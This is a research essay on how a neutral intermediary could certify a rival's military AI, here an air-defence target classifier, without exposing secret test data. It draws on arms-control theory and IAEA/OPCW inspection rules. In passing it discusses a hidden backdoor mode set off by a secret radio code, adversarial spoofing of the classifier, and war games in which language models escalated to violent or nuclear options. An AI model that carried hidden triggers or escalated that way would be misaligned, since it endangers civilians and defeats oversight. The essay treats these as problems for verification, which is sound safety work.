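# Neutral third parties as certifiers of military AI safety between rival states

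## What the third party would do and why rivals might need one

Third-party certification of military AI is a proposed way for one state to show a rival that a military AI system is safe in some stated respect without handing over the test results. An intermediary that both states accept would examine the evidence in confidence and report only a verdict. The idea borrows from software auditing and from arms control, where international inspectors visit sensitive nuclear and chemical sites. No state is publicly known to have used such an arrangement for military AI, so any description of how it would work is a proposal or an analogy.

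Suppose State A has an AI system that identifies targets for its air defences. The system combines radar tracks, radio signals and flight plans to label each aircraft as civil, friendly or hostile. State B, a rival whose airliners fly close to A's border, fears that the system will label one of them hostile, or make some other mistake in a crisis, when A's crews have only seconds to overrule it. A has test results that would reassure B, but they would also show B how to defeat the system.

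A has selfish reasons to want B reassured. If B thinks the system is erratic, B may plan to destroy it at the start of any crisis. And if the system fires in error, A will want B to believe it was an error. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a similar worry from Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, that a country hit by an AI-enabled cyberattack might struggle to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered.

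A is the disclosing state and B is its rival. Technical papers call them the prover and the verifier. The intermediary issues a certificate, which records whether a named version of the system met a stated claim under stated conditions.

### What the evidence contains and what it gives away

Assurance evidence is the test results, failure records, data, documents and arguments that a developer offers to show that a system behaves safely. For the air-defence system, it would include at least the items below, all of which B could put to military use.

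| Evidence | What B could check with it | What B could use against the system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test reports | How often the system labelled an airliner hostile, and in which trials | Detection rates by aircraft type, range and weather, and so the best way to approach |
| Failure cases | What caused each error and whether A fixed it | A list of situations that confuse the system |
| Data sets | Whether A's trials covered B's airliners, faulty equipment and radio jamming | Which of B's military aircraft A has recorded, how well, and with what sensors |
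| The model itself (code and trained parameters) | Anything, since B could run its own tests | Unlimited private practice at fooling it, or a copy |
| Operating envelope (the range of conditions for which A tested and approved the system) | Whether A uses the system only where it works | The conditions in which A must switch it off or distrust it |

Failure cases are probably the most awkward item, because a safety failure is often also a military weakness. Suppose A's records show that the system labelled an airliner hostile after the plane's transponder, the radio that broadcasts its identity, broke down. B learns from this that the system relies heavily on transponders to identify civil aircraft, and the obvious next step is to fit one to a bomber. If B did so, A would have to trust transponders less, which would put B's real airliners in more danger.

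A could black out the details and share only the error rates, but even those can reveal a weakness. Such a system would typically give each aircraft a threat score and recommend firing above some threshold. Raising the threshold spares more airliners but also lets through more bombers. So if B learns that the system almost never flags an airliner, and knows roughly how good A's sensors are, B can make a decent guess at how often it misses an attacker. B could learn a little even if A shared only that the system had passed.

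The evidence that would convince B most also tends to reveal the most of A's secrets. If A gave B the model, B would not need to take A's word for anything, but A would have no air-defence secrets left. A short declaration that the system is safe would reveal no secrets, but B would have no reason to believe it.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

This problem is much older than AI. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Coe and Vaynman argue that it is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though both sides would save money by negotiating the same balance of power instead of reaching it through an arms race. They argue that states refuse inspections because inspectors looking for forbidden weapons also learn other things, such as where a base is vulnerable. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, incomplete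 because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in.

They set this out in a model with an arming state, which might secretly build weapons, and a monitoring state, which watches it. (In the air-defence case A is the one under observation and B does the watching.) In each round the arming state can invest in new weapons at a cost *k*. The investment succeeds with probability λ, and success becomes visible at once. If it fails, the monitoring state still detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when the arming state admits inspectors. A deal deters secret cheating if

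δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

Here δ is the weight the states put on the next round compared with this one. *S* is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for good behaviour, equal to what the deal saves compared with its collapse. *G* is what the arming state would gain from having the new weapons, compared with being caught and punished. The left side is therefore the reward a cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Everything except τ depends on the weapons and the rivalry, so the inequality sets a minimum level of monitoring. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.

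The monitoring state must also have no wish to break the deal. Write *W*(τ) for what it could get from a war or arms race, given all that it has learned from monitoring at level τ. Write *R* for what the arming state could get by throwing the inspectors out and arming openly. The deal has to be worth at least as much as these two temptations together:

1 + δ*W*(τ) + *R* ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The right side is the total value the two states can share over all future rounds, and the 1 on the left is the value of the current round. As inspectors see more, *W*(τ) rises until the monitoring state would rather exploit its knowledge than keep its promise. So this inequality, the security requirement, sets a maximum level of monitoring. When spying from outside is not good enough, a deal is possible only if the minimum level of monitoring is no higher than this maximum.

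If inspection revealed nothing of military use, *W* would not rise, and the states could always reach a deal. However tempting it was to cheat, they could add inspectors until cheating became hopeless.

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods. In one, between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the dockyards, but not armies or air forces, which would have needed inspectors. Britain resisted inspection partly to hide that its stocks of war material were dangerously low. In another, the 1990s, Iraq obstructed inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that ran his personal security. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it feared that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow the regime. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

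The Cold War is the most useful comparison. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either. The 1987 treaty succeeded with narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Both attempts involved the same rivals and weapons, so this is better evidence than the other two cases. But Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their military was hiding incompetence more than strength, so the narrower inspections do not fully explain the treaty's success.

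The arms races in these periods account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure does not show how much of the failure to stop them came from the trade-off, and earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Still, the evidence from governments' own papers that they worried about this problem seems strong.

The argument carries over imperfectly to the air-defence system, since Coe and Vaynman model a state that might build forbidden weapons, while A is tempted to overstate how safe a permitted one is. But B still has to see enough to catch a false claim, and A still has to make sure B learns little else. If anything, the trade-off looks worse in the AI case. Coe and Vaynman expect it to be severe when other secrets sit close to the thing under inspection, and here the same files contain both the proof of safety and the guide to defeating the system. Outside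 observation does not help much, because satellites can photograph A's radars and launchers but cannot measure the software's error rate.

### How an intermediary could get round it

Coe and Vaynman mention a third-party monitor as one way to avoid the trade-off. The monitor would get the access it needed and would reveal only whether the state was complying. They write, "In principle, this averts the trade-off altogether." In their model, τ would depend on what the monitor sees, which could be a great deal, while *W* would depend on what the rival sees, which would be only the monitor's finding on compliance.

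For the air-defence case, information might flow like this:

1. A and B agree on the claim, the test, and the exact form of the answer.
2. A gives the intermediary the evidence, or lets it run the test itself.
3. The intermediary checks that the evidence is real and belongs to the version of the system that A has named.
4. The intermediary sends B the certificate and keeps everything else from B.

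The third party might not need to see all the raw data. It could use an information barrier, which is equipment that measures a secret object and gives out only an agreed answer. It could also use confidential computing, in which protected hardware runs agreed code on private data and releases only the agreed output.

Coe and Vaynman see two practical obstacles. B may suspect that the intermediary favours A and would hide a failure. A may suspect that B's spies will infiltrate the intermediary, as the United States reportedly did with UNSCOM, the United Nations commission that inspected Iraq in the 1990s. Coe and Vaynman do not include these fears in their equations, but they could be added. If B thinks there is a probability *q* that the intermediary would hide a failure, the effective level of monitoring falls from τ to (1 − *q*)τ. If A expects leaks, *W* rises back towards its value when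 B does the inspecting. An intermediary that neither side trusts could leave them no better off than direct inspection, with an extra organisation to pay for.

A lot depends on who does the certifying. An international organisation could answer to many governments, including A and B, but information could leak through any of them. A laboratory in a neutral state might have better engineers and answer to fewer governments, but B would have to believe that the state would stay neutral in a crisis as well as in peacetime. A trusted independent auditor would depend on its professional reputation and would need protection from any government that could put pressure on it.

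A certifier makes a finding of fact in its own name, and that finding may turn out to be wrong. It therefore needs technical skill, real access, and the freedom to say "fail". Neutral parties more often do two other jobs for rivals, mediating and passing on documents. A mediator helps two governments reach an agreement, and can do it well without ever seeing a test report or deciding whether one is true. A go-between delivers whatever documents A has chosen to share, so B gets all the military value in them but still has only A's word that they are genuine. A state with a long record of hosting peace talks may not have any of the skill, access or freedom that a certifier needs.

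### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

The United States and China are the obvious candidates for such an arrangement, but their talks on military AI have not reached verification of any kind. American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. The meeting focused on military uses, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes it as a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* reports that the Geneva channel then lapsed when the US administration changed.

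Talks resumed in 2026. At a Washington summit in September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with a session due in November, and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. The dialogue and the channel have no enforcement or verification mechanisms, so *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) classes them as confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps to reduce misunderstanding, and not as arms control.

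An incident channel would be useful in the air-defence case because, if the system fired on one of B's aircraft, A could call within minutes to say that it was a mistake. But B would have only A's word for it, when A had the most reason to lie. A certificate issued months earlier might give B some grounds for judging how likely such a mistake was. B might also not answer the call. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts the value of the existing military hotline because, as AsiaOne reports, Chinese officials refused American calls during the "spy balloon" incident of February 2023.

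The plan closest to certification concerns testing. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared methods would help, since A and B must agree on what counts as a good test before they can agree on a certificate. But Bessent described exchanging methods rather than results, and for models awaiting release rather than weapons already in service.

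Ten days later, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent announced an understanding on military AI. His wording varies, even within the one interview covered in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He says in one sentence that humans must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in another that they must be involved only in launching a "major military operation". The difference matters for air defence, because firing one missile at one aircraft is plainly a military decision but probably not a major operation. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work in practice, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), so it remains unclear whether a human would have to be involved in firing that missile.

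Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University had warned of this sort of ambiguity in September, in proposals from a long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University. Jiang urged the two countries to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control" so that they could not use the same words to justify different degrees of machine autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. Until the two countries agree on a definition, an intermediary would have no common standard for certifying human control.

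## Choosing a safety claim that can be certified without the data

No intermediary could certify that A's air-defence system is "safe", because nobody has settled what would count as a failure. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, suggests that militaries ask whether a specific system does its task lawfully in a specific context, rather than whether AI can be trustworthy. B can narrow its question in the same way and ask whether A's system will mistake B's airliners for attackers.

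Engineers do this narrowing with an assurance case, a structured argument that connects a broad claim to evidence. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises developers to split a top-level claim into subclaims until each is specific enough to support with evidence. It also advises them to write down the "defeaters", the reasons a claim might be false.

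For A's system, "safe for B's airliners" might split into claims that the software recognises airliners, that operators catch its mistakes, and that it cannot fire before they have had the chance. The claim about recognition could then read:

> On its peacetime settings, version 4.2 of the system labels fewer than 1 in 1,000 of B's airliners flying on published routes as hostile.

An outsider can check this once A and B have agreed what counts as one flight and how long a hostile label must last before it counts as an error. The wording also protects A because it defines the operating envelope by where B's airliners fly, which B already knows. A does not have to list the ranges and weather in which its sensors perform poorly.

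### Four kinds of claim

A and B could ask for a certificate on a process, on performance, on design, or on the absence of some function.

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence the intermediary needs | What B learns from a pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Process | A ran the agreed test on version 4.2, using trials its developers had never seen | Test plan, dated logs, an observer's account | Little beyond the conditions that A thought worth testing |
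| Performance | Version 4.2 labels fewer than 1 in 1,000 airliners hostile | The system and a representative set of trials, or complete test records | A limit on one error rate, and a hint about how cautious A's settings are |
| Design | The launcher cannot fire until an operator approves that target | Wiring, code and connections of the firing controls | A can fire only as fast as its operators can approve targets |
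| Negative | The system has no hidden mode that targets B's government aircraft | In principle, every component and all the code | A has given up an option that B would otherwise have to guard against |

Process claims are the easiest to certify but the least reassuring. A could test a system well, get terrible results and deploy it anyway, and the certificate would still be true.

Design claims offer B more because they cover what the system can do, not just how it did in a test. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) proposes a way to check them without opening the whole system. The inspector examines only the subsystem that releases the weapon, which Mittelsteadt calls a verification zone. Everything else can stay closed, but the inspector has to assume that AI could be running anywhere in the closed part. The inspector then traces where commands to the weapon come from. The system fails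 if a command to fire could come from the closed part, and passes if it could come only from a human's controls, which the inspector has also examined.

To make the tracing manageable, every command would go through a single checkpoint whose code is short enough for an inspector to understand. In A's system, the checkpoint could let the AI relay a target's position but block any command to fire that did not come from the operator's console.

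Mittelsteadt offers this as a starting point for engineers and concedes that the parts of existing systems are often too interconnected to separate this way. A would probably have to wait and build the checkpoint into its next system. It would also have to accept that B, knowing an operator must approve every shot, might plan to send many aircraft at once.

A bigger problem is that a checkpoint can show only that someone pressed a key. That person might have had two seconds to decide and no information except what the AI displayed. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a similar warning from a September hearing in Washington. A would need a separate performance claim, based on trials with real crews, to show how often operators reject a wrong recommendation in time.

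Design claims also need careful wording. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Official definitions are loose. Under US policy, a weapon counts as semi-autonomous if its designers intend it to engage only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A weapon that needs only one approval to attack a whole formation of aircraft might therefore qualify. A and B would do better to avoid such labels and certify a physical event, such as one key press for each missile.

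### The burden of proving a negative

Suppose B fears the hidden mode in the last row of the table, and A insists it does not exist. Testing could reveal the mode in a single trial but could never rule it out, because the mode might depend on a trigger that the testers never try. If the trigger were a 64-bit code in a radio message, a tester trying a million codes a second would need about 585,000 years to try them all.

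The intermediary could read the code instead, but Mittelsteadt explains that many experts believe it would need to see all of it, because any unseen part could hide a program that controls the forbidden function. Even full access might not be enough to verify a negative claim, since machine learning often produces software that its own engineers cannot decipher. Negative claims therefore require more access than other claims and remain less certain even when that access is granted.

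Inspecting hardware is less intrusive. If the unit that releases the weapon contains no specialised AI chip and has no connection to one, AI probably does not control it. But ordinary processors can also run AI, though usually more slowly. Mittelsteadt recommends the method mainly as a first pass.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a different negative claim, that a state has carried out no large AI training runs in secret. Daley concludes, "We will not prove the negative." The more modest goal is to detect any cheating that matters early enough to respond. That goal makes sense for large training runs, which need a lot of chips and power and leave evidence before the model is finished. It makes less sense for a hidden mode, which A could install in minutes and B might first learn of when A used it.

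Sometimes A and B can replace a negative claim with a design claim. The intermediary cannot show that no AI in the system would ever order a launch, but it might be able to show that no such order can reach the launcher except through the checkpoint. Engineers could check something as small as the checkpoint with formal verification, a mathematical proof that covers every possible state of a design instead of a sample. The Department of Defense cautions in its guidebook that these proofs can become very expensive for large systems and may not suit complex interactions with the physical world. The proofs could work for a checkpoint, but probably not for software that has to recognise an airliner on radar.

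The substitution does not always give B what it wants. Even a perfect checkpoint would not rule out the hidden mode, because the AI could still label a government aircraft hostile and an unsuspecting operator could approve the shot.

### How the US military tests AI now

US Department of Defense rules give some idea of the evidence that A might hold. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational testing, which checks whether a system works in realistic conditions. Developers train the model on one set of data and tune it on a second. They share a third with the testers so that both groups evaluate the finished model consistently. The testers keep a fourth set to themselves, which must share no items with the other three and must include examples unlike those the model has already seen.

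Testers examine the model as part of the whole system, including its operators. They evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. They must also attack the system, for example by poisoning its data or feeding it inputs designed to fool it.

The results apply to one version of the software. Training a model twice on the same data can produce two different models, as the Department of Defense warns in the manual, and compressing a model to run on other hardware may change how it behaves. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires new tests after changes to an autonomous weapon, to make sure the changes have not degraded critical safety features. A new operating state, such as a wartime mode, may also need its own tests. B therefore could not be certain that a certificate for version 4.2 held for version 4.3, and would need some way to find out which version A was using.

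The results also depend on the operating envelope. Callahan points out that a model with near-perfect accuracy in a clean test may struggle on a battlefield, where someone can make a commercial vehicle look like a military truck. Callahan works for Scale AI, which develops AI evaluations and stands to gain from more testing, but Pentagon officials describe the same problem. In the guidebook, they list weather, terrain, background traffic and enemy action among the conditions that matter, and estimate that an autonomous system could face billions to trillions of combinations. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of these. The officials add that many of the most serious failures are very rare, so testing has to continue after a system enters service.

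The Pentagon has not yet settled on a procedure for some kinds of AI. The 2024 manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) until methods for testing them mature. If A were American, the manual would cover its aircraft classifier, assuming the classifier had learned from labelled examples, but not a language model that advised A's generals.

### How many clean trials a performance claim needs

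The Pentagon's secret fourth set of data is an obvious model for certifying performance. The intermediary could hold a set of recorded flights that A's developers had never seen, run version 4.2 on them, and count how many airliners it labelled hostile.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The intermediary wants to rule out any failure rate so high that a clean run would have been a fluke, with a probability below 5%. The highest rate it cannot rule out is the solution to

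(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this value of *p* the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. To bring it below 1 in 1,000, the system needs 2,995 trials without a failure.

A's system could fail this test even if it were ten times better than the claim. With a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, it would have a 26% chance of making at least one error in 2,995 trials. A and B could agree in advance to tolerate one error, but they would then need 4,742 trials for the same confidence. They should not let A retake the test until it passes, because a system with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing on one attempt but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten.

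B may also find 1 in 1,000 too high. If 200 of its airliners pass A's border each day, that rate allows one to be labelled hostile every five days on average. Showing a rate below 1 in a million would take about three million trials without an error, and A would need 41 years to record that many flights. A would therefore have to simulate most of them, and the intermediary would have to decide whether the simulator was realistic.

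The trials must also be independent. If A made 3,000 trials by replaying 300 flights with small changes, they might provide little more evidence than 300 independent trials, which would support a bound of only 1 in 100.

The bound applies only to conditions like those in the test, in the same proportions. If 1% of the flights had a broken transponder, about 30 of the 2,995 trials would cover that case. Thirty clean trials give an upper bound of nearly 1 in 10. So the system could pass overall and still mistake one in every eleven or twelve airliners with broken transponders for hostile aircraft. A and B could demand 2,995 clean trials for each condition that worries them, but not for billions of combinations of conditions.

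The calculation is invalid under deliberate deception because it treats future flights as random draws from the same pool as the test flights. An enemy looks for one input that fools the system and then uses it every time. The failure rate could then be close to 100%, even if ordinary flights almost never caused an error.

B has no reason to make its own airliners look hostile, but a third party that wanted to start a war might do so, perhaps by transmitting false signals near an airliner. If B fitted transponders to its bombers, A would probably change its system's settings, so the certificate would no longer describe the version in use.

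Testers can try to anticipate such tricks, but the Department of Defense warns in its guidebook that their assumptions about an adversary may not match real threats. The intermediary could truthfully certify that version 4.2 withstood a particular list of attacks, but not estimate how often it would fail against attacks that nobody had thought of.

### What repeated verdicts reveal

One pass-or-fail answer usually reveals little, but B may want to ask more than once. For example, B might ask several questions about the distance at which A's system can recognise an aircraft. B has a legitimate reason to ask, because earlier recognition gives A's crews more time to correct a mistake, but knowing the distance would also be very useful to B's bomber pilots.

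B initially knows only that the maximum distance at which the system can recognise an airliner is between 0 and 400 km. It asks whether the system can do so at 200 km, and the intermediary answers "pass". B then asks about 300 km and hears "fail", so it asks about 250 km. Each answer halves the remaining interval, which is 400/2ᵏ km wide after *k* answers. Ten answers narrow the secret distance to an interval of about 400 metres, even though the intermediary has released no measurements.

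This works because B chooses each threshold after hearing the previous answer. If B had to name all ten thresholds at the start, its best option would be to space them evenly, and the answers would narrow the distance to one of eleven gaps, each about 36 km wide. In general, *k* thresholds chosen one after another can separate 2ᵏ possibilities, while *k* thresholds fixed in advance can separate only *k* + 1.

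A and B should therefore fix every threshold before the first test and limit the number of questions. The limit also protects B, because it stops A from repeating a test until it passes by chance. A and B also need to agree on all the questions at the start, because if A refused one halfway through, B could guess why.

New software versions make this harder. If A updates its system four times a year and B can propose a different threshold for each update, B will have its ten answers in two and a half years. Using the same threshold for every version would prevent this, as long as the threshold was based on B's safety needs. If A proposed an odd figure such as 1 in 1,300, B might suspect that A had chosen it to be just above its own test results.

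Even with these rules, B could combine the answers with what it already knows. Daley discusses monitoring AI training, where a rival could compare a series of narrow reports with satellite images, hiring and publications, and could store the reports until it had better tools to analyse them. Daley wants designers of any such scheme to measure how much information it leaks under repeated queries. For the air-defence system, that would mean having a team play B and try to reconstruct A's secrets from the verdicts and public information.

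### Whether AI offers anything to measure

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) doubt that the kind of verification used for nuclear weapons can work for AI. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. Under the 1987 treaty, for example, neutron readings distinguished two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz know of no similar method for detecting harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens. Interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, may eventually provide one, but they do not think its results are conclusive enough yet to persuade all the experts.

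Fujimoto and Benz are most worried about escalation. They cite war games in which researchers had five language models play national decision-makers. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that nobody can currently verify whether an advanced model in military use will make a decision that leads to catastrophe.

This is a negative claim, and their argument seems right for negative claims. They also compare military AI with biological weapons, where decades of negotiation have failed to produce a formal verification system, partly because so much of the technology has peaceful uses. The air-defence system has a similar problem on a small scale, because A could use the software that recognises airliners to attack them instead of sparing them.

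The argument is much weaker for process and design claims. Whether A ran a test last March is a historical fact, and the intermediary can establish it from logs and witnesses if the records are genuine. The wiring between a console and a launcher is a physical object, like a missile, and two engineers who trace it should reach the same answer.

Performance claims are somewhere in between. If two laboratories run version 4.2 on the same 2,995 recordings under the same settings, they should count roughly the same number of errors, so the count can be fairly objective. But there is no objective way to choose the recordings. A physicist can explain why one missile gives off a different neutron signal from another, but the Department of Defense notes in its guidebook that there may be no underlying physics model that consistently predicts what components built by machine learning will do. Nobody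 can work out in advance which flights will cause errors, so A and B would have to negotiate which recordings to include in the test.

But nuclear verification involved similar bargaining. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, and neither came from a technical expert. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests. A and B would similarly have to decide how many trials, and which ones, were enough.

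## Using an international organisation: lessons from nuclear and chemical inspectors

Once A and B have agreed on a claim and a test, they need someone to run the test. Two international organisations already do comparable work. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civil nuclear material into bombs. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that states destroy their chemical weapons and make no new ones. Both learn one government's secrets and report conclusions to other governments, and they have had decades to work out rules for doing so.

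### From declaration to conclusion

Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, every member state without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection that covers all the state's peaceful nuclear activities. The terms follow a template, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which officials call INFCIRC/153. After the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, the agency's members negotiated a second template, the Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), which gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

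A normal cycle goes like this:

1. The state reports all its nuclear material and describes the design of each plant. After that, it reports changes in its stocks within 30 days of the end of each month.
2. Inspectors visit. They give 24 hours' notice at most sites with plutonium or highly enriched uranium and a week's notice at others, but some visits come without warning. They compare the state's reports with the plant's records and measure the material themselves.
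3. Inspectors watch the operator take samples and can take duplicates for the agency to analyse.
4. The agency calculates how much material is missing.
5. The agency sends the state its results, normally within 60 days, and reports to its Board of Governors once a year, as described in IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016).

The calculation in the fourth step is simple bookkeeping:

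missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. It should have 110 kg left, but inspectors measure 109.6 kg, so 0.4 kg is missing. If the measurements have a combined standard error of 0.3 kg, measurement error alone would produce a shortfall at least that large about 9% of the time. The agency therefore reports the missing amount with its limits of accuracy, and does not claim to have shown that nobody took any plutonium.

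The template also limits how much time inspectors can spend at a site. For a plant that handles *E* kilograms of plutonium, the usual maximum is 30√*E* inspector-days a year. A plant with 400 kg would get up to 600 inspector-days, equivalent to two inspectors working full time. A could ask for a similar cap on testing hours, so that the intermediary could not keep testing until it understood the whole system.

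If the numbers do not add up, the state gets a chance to explain before the agency draws a conclusion. The board can eventually find that the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" and report the state to the UN Security Council, without having to prove that the state made a bomb. A certifier of military AI would need the same option, because otherwise A could avoid a "fail" by withholding the evidence that would justify it.

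### What the board and other governments see

Under INFCIRC/153, the agency must not pass on anything it learns to any state, organisation or person. However, it can give the Board of Governors specific information about a state if its job requires it.

| Who | What they normally receive |
| --- | --- |
| The inspected state | The results of each inspection and the agency's conclusions |
| The board | A yearly report on all states, plus details of particular cases where necessary |
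| Other governments and the public | Overall conclusions, and summaries of nuclear stocks if the board and the states concerned agree |

The exception matters because the board consists of 35 governments, and in practice the United States, Russia and China always have seats. If A and B were two of these countries, B would be a member of the one outside body that can receive A's details. The board also leaks, and news agencies often publish the contents of confidential reports on Iran the day board members receive them.

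This is tolerable for nuclear safeguards because the details are mostly quantities of uranium and descriptions of civil plants, but it would not be for a list of the situations that confuse A's air-defence software. A would probably insist that the intermediary's governing body receive only the certificate, even when the two sides disagreed about the result, so somebody else would have to settle disputes. A and B might borrow the INFCIRC/153 procedure for disputes between a state and the agency, in which each side picks one arbitrator and those two pick a third, perhaps choosing only people from other countries.

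### Keeping secrets during an inspection

The simplest protection is to leave sensitive documents where they are. A state can ask the IAEA to examine sensitive design information on the state's own premises. The agency explains that the documents then usually stay at the plant under its seal. A could likewise let the intermediary test version 4.2 in a laboratory on A's territory and seal the results there. This makes theft harder, but B might worry about what A could do in a building it controls.

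A state can also refuse particular inspectors. Under INFCIRC/153, the agency proposes a name and the state has 30 days to accept or reject it. Under the Additional Protocol, three months of silence counts as acceptance. The state can withdraw its acceptance later, as Iran did in September 2023 when it barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the agency's head can refer the matter to the board.

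A would certainly want this right, to exclude B's citizens and anyone it suspected of spying for B. But B would need a veto too, because it would not believe a certificate from examiners whom A had chosen by rejecting everyone else. Nuclear safeguards, however, give a suspicious neighbour no say in who inspects.

#### Managed access

Managed access lets a state hide some things from inspectors as long as the inspectors can still answer the question they came to answer. For example, the state can choose a route through a building that avoids certain rooms but still shows inspectors what the building is for. Under the Additional Protocol, a state can ask for managed access to keep information that would help others build nuclear weapons from spreading, to meet safety or physical security requirements, or to protect commercial secrets.

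The negotiators deliberately left military secrecy off the protocol's list of grounds for managed access. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) follows the argument through the meetings of 1996 and 1997. Germany wanted to add "classified" information, and Australia wanted to add national security. The Netherlands objected that a state could then classify whatever it wanted. The United States, drawing on its experience of inspections with the former Soviet Union, supported managed access but did not want it to cover everything. The final text includes neither term.

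The negotiators split the decision between the state and the agency. The state decides which facts are commercially sensitive, for example, and the agency decides what its inspectors need to do. Greece wanted to write the agency's part into the text, but the chairman thought this unnecessary because there was already a general understanding about it.

A could not accept the nuclear list of grounds as it stands, because almost everything about an air-defence system is a military secret. But adding military secrecy to the list would raise the Dutch objection. A and B could avoid this by agreeing in advance on exactly what A may hide. For example, A might be allowed to hide its radar frequencies, but not whether a trial ended with a hostile label.

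Even a precise list would leave hard cases. Suppose A shows the intermediary the label the system gave each flight, but hides the radar recordings. The intermediary can count the errors but cannot tell whether the recordings came from real airliners. Under the nuclear rules, the agency could say it needed to see the recordings, and A would have to find some way to satisfy it. If A refused, the intermediary should not issue a certificate.

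#### Coded samples

The IAEA protects some evidence by hiding where it came from. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, which pick up particles of uranium or plutonium too small to see. The agency replaces the site's name with a code and sends the cloths to laboratories in several countries. The scientists there can measure the particles without knowing which state the cloths came from. The agency also sends samples with known contents to check the laboratories' work.

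Coding works well for a speck of uranium, which scientists can analyse without learning much about the plant it came from. Radar recordings are harder to disguise because they contain flight paths, and anyone who recognised the airports would know whose radar had made them. A code also would not hide the source if A were the only state being tested.

The control samples are a more useful precedent. The intermediary could give a laboratory several systems, including some with known error rates, without saying which one was A's. A laboratory that wanted to help A would not know which errors to ignore. But engineers might recognise A's software from its behaviour, so the controls would have to resemble it closely, and building them could be expensive.

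### How chemical inspectors handle military secrets

The OPCW has more experience with military sites. Its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* covers both military and civil facilities, and its inspectors have watched the United States and Russia destroy chemical weapons.

Inspectors may ask only for information they need, and they may not record anything they see by accident that is irrelevant to compliance. Their reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance. If those facts are sensitive, the OPCW must put them in a less sensitive form before sending them to other governments. Photographs and plans can stay locked up at the site. The OPCW also classifies confidential information as restricted, protected or highly protected (OPCW, 2008). The grade depends on how much damage a leak could do and how much advantage it could give someone else.

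The OPCW is less secretive than the IAEA in one way, because member states routinely receive each other's declarations. This helps them compare the declarations with their own intelligence. A could similarly give B the certificate's exact wording and the test procedure while withholding the results.

The penalties for leaking are less reassuring. The OPCW's head can punish staff and, in serious cases, remove their immunity from prosecution, but the organisation accepts no liability for leaks by its staff. Employees must never disclose what they learn, even after they leave, but their individual secrecy agreements last only five years after departure. An air-defence system could remain in service for decades. If a former inspector revealed how to fool it, A might have to rebuild it at its own expense.

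#### Two laboratories instead of one

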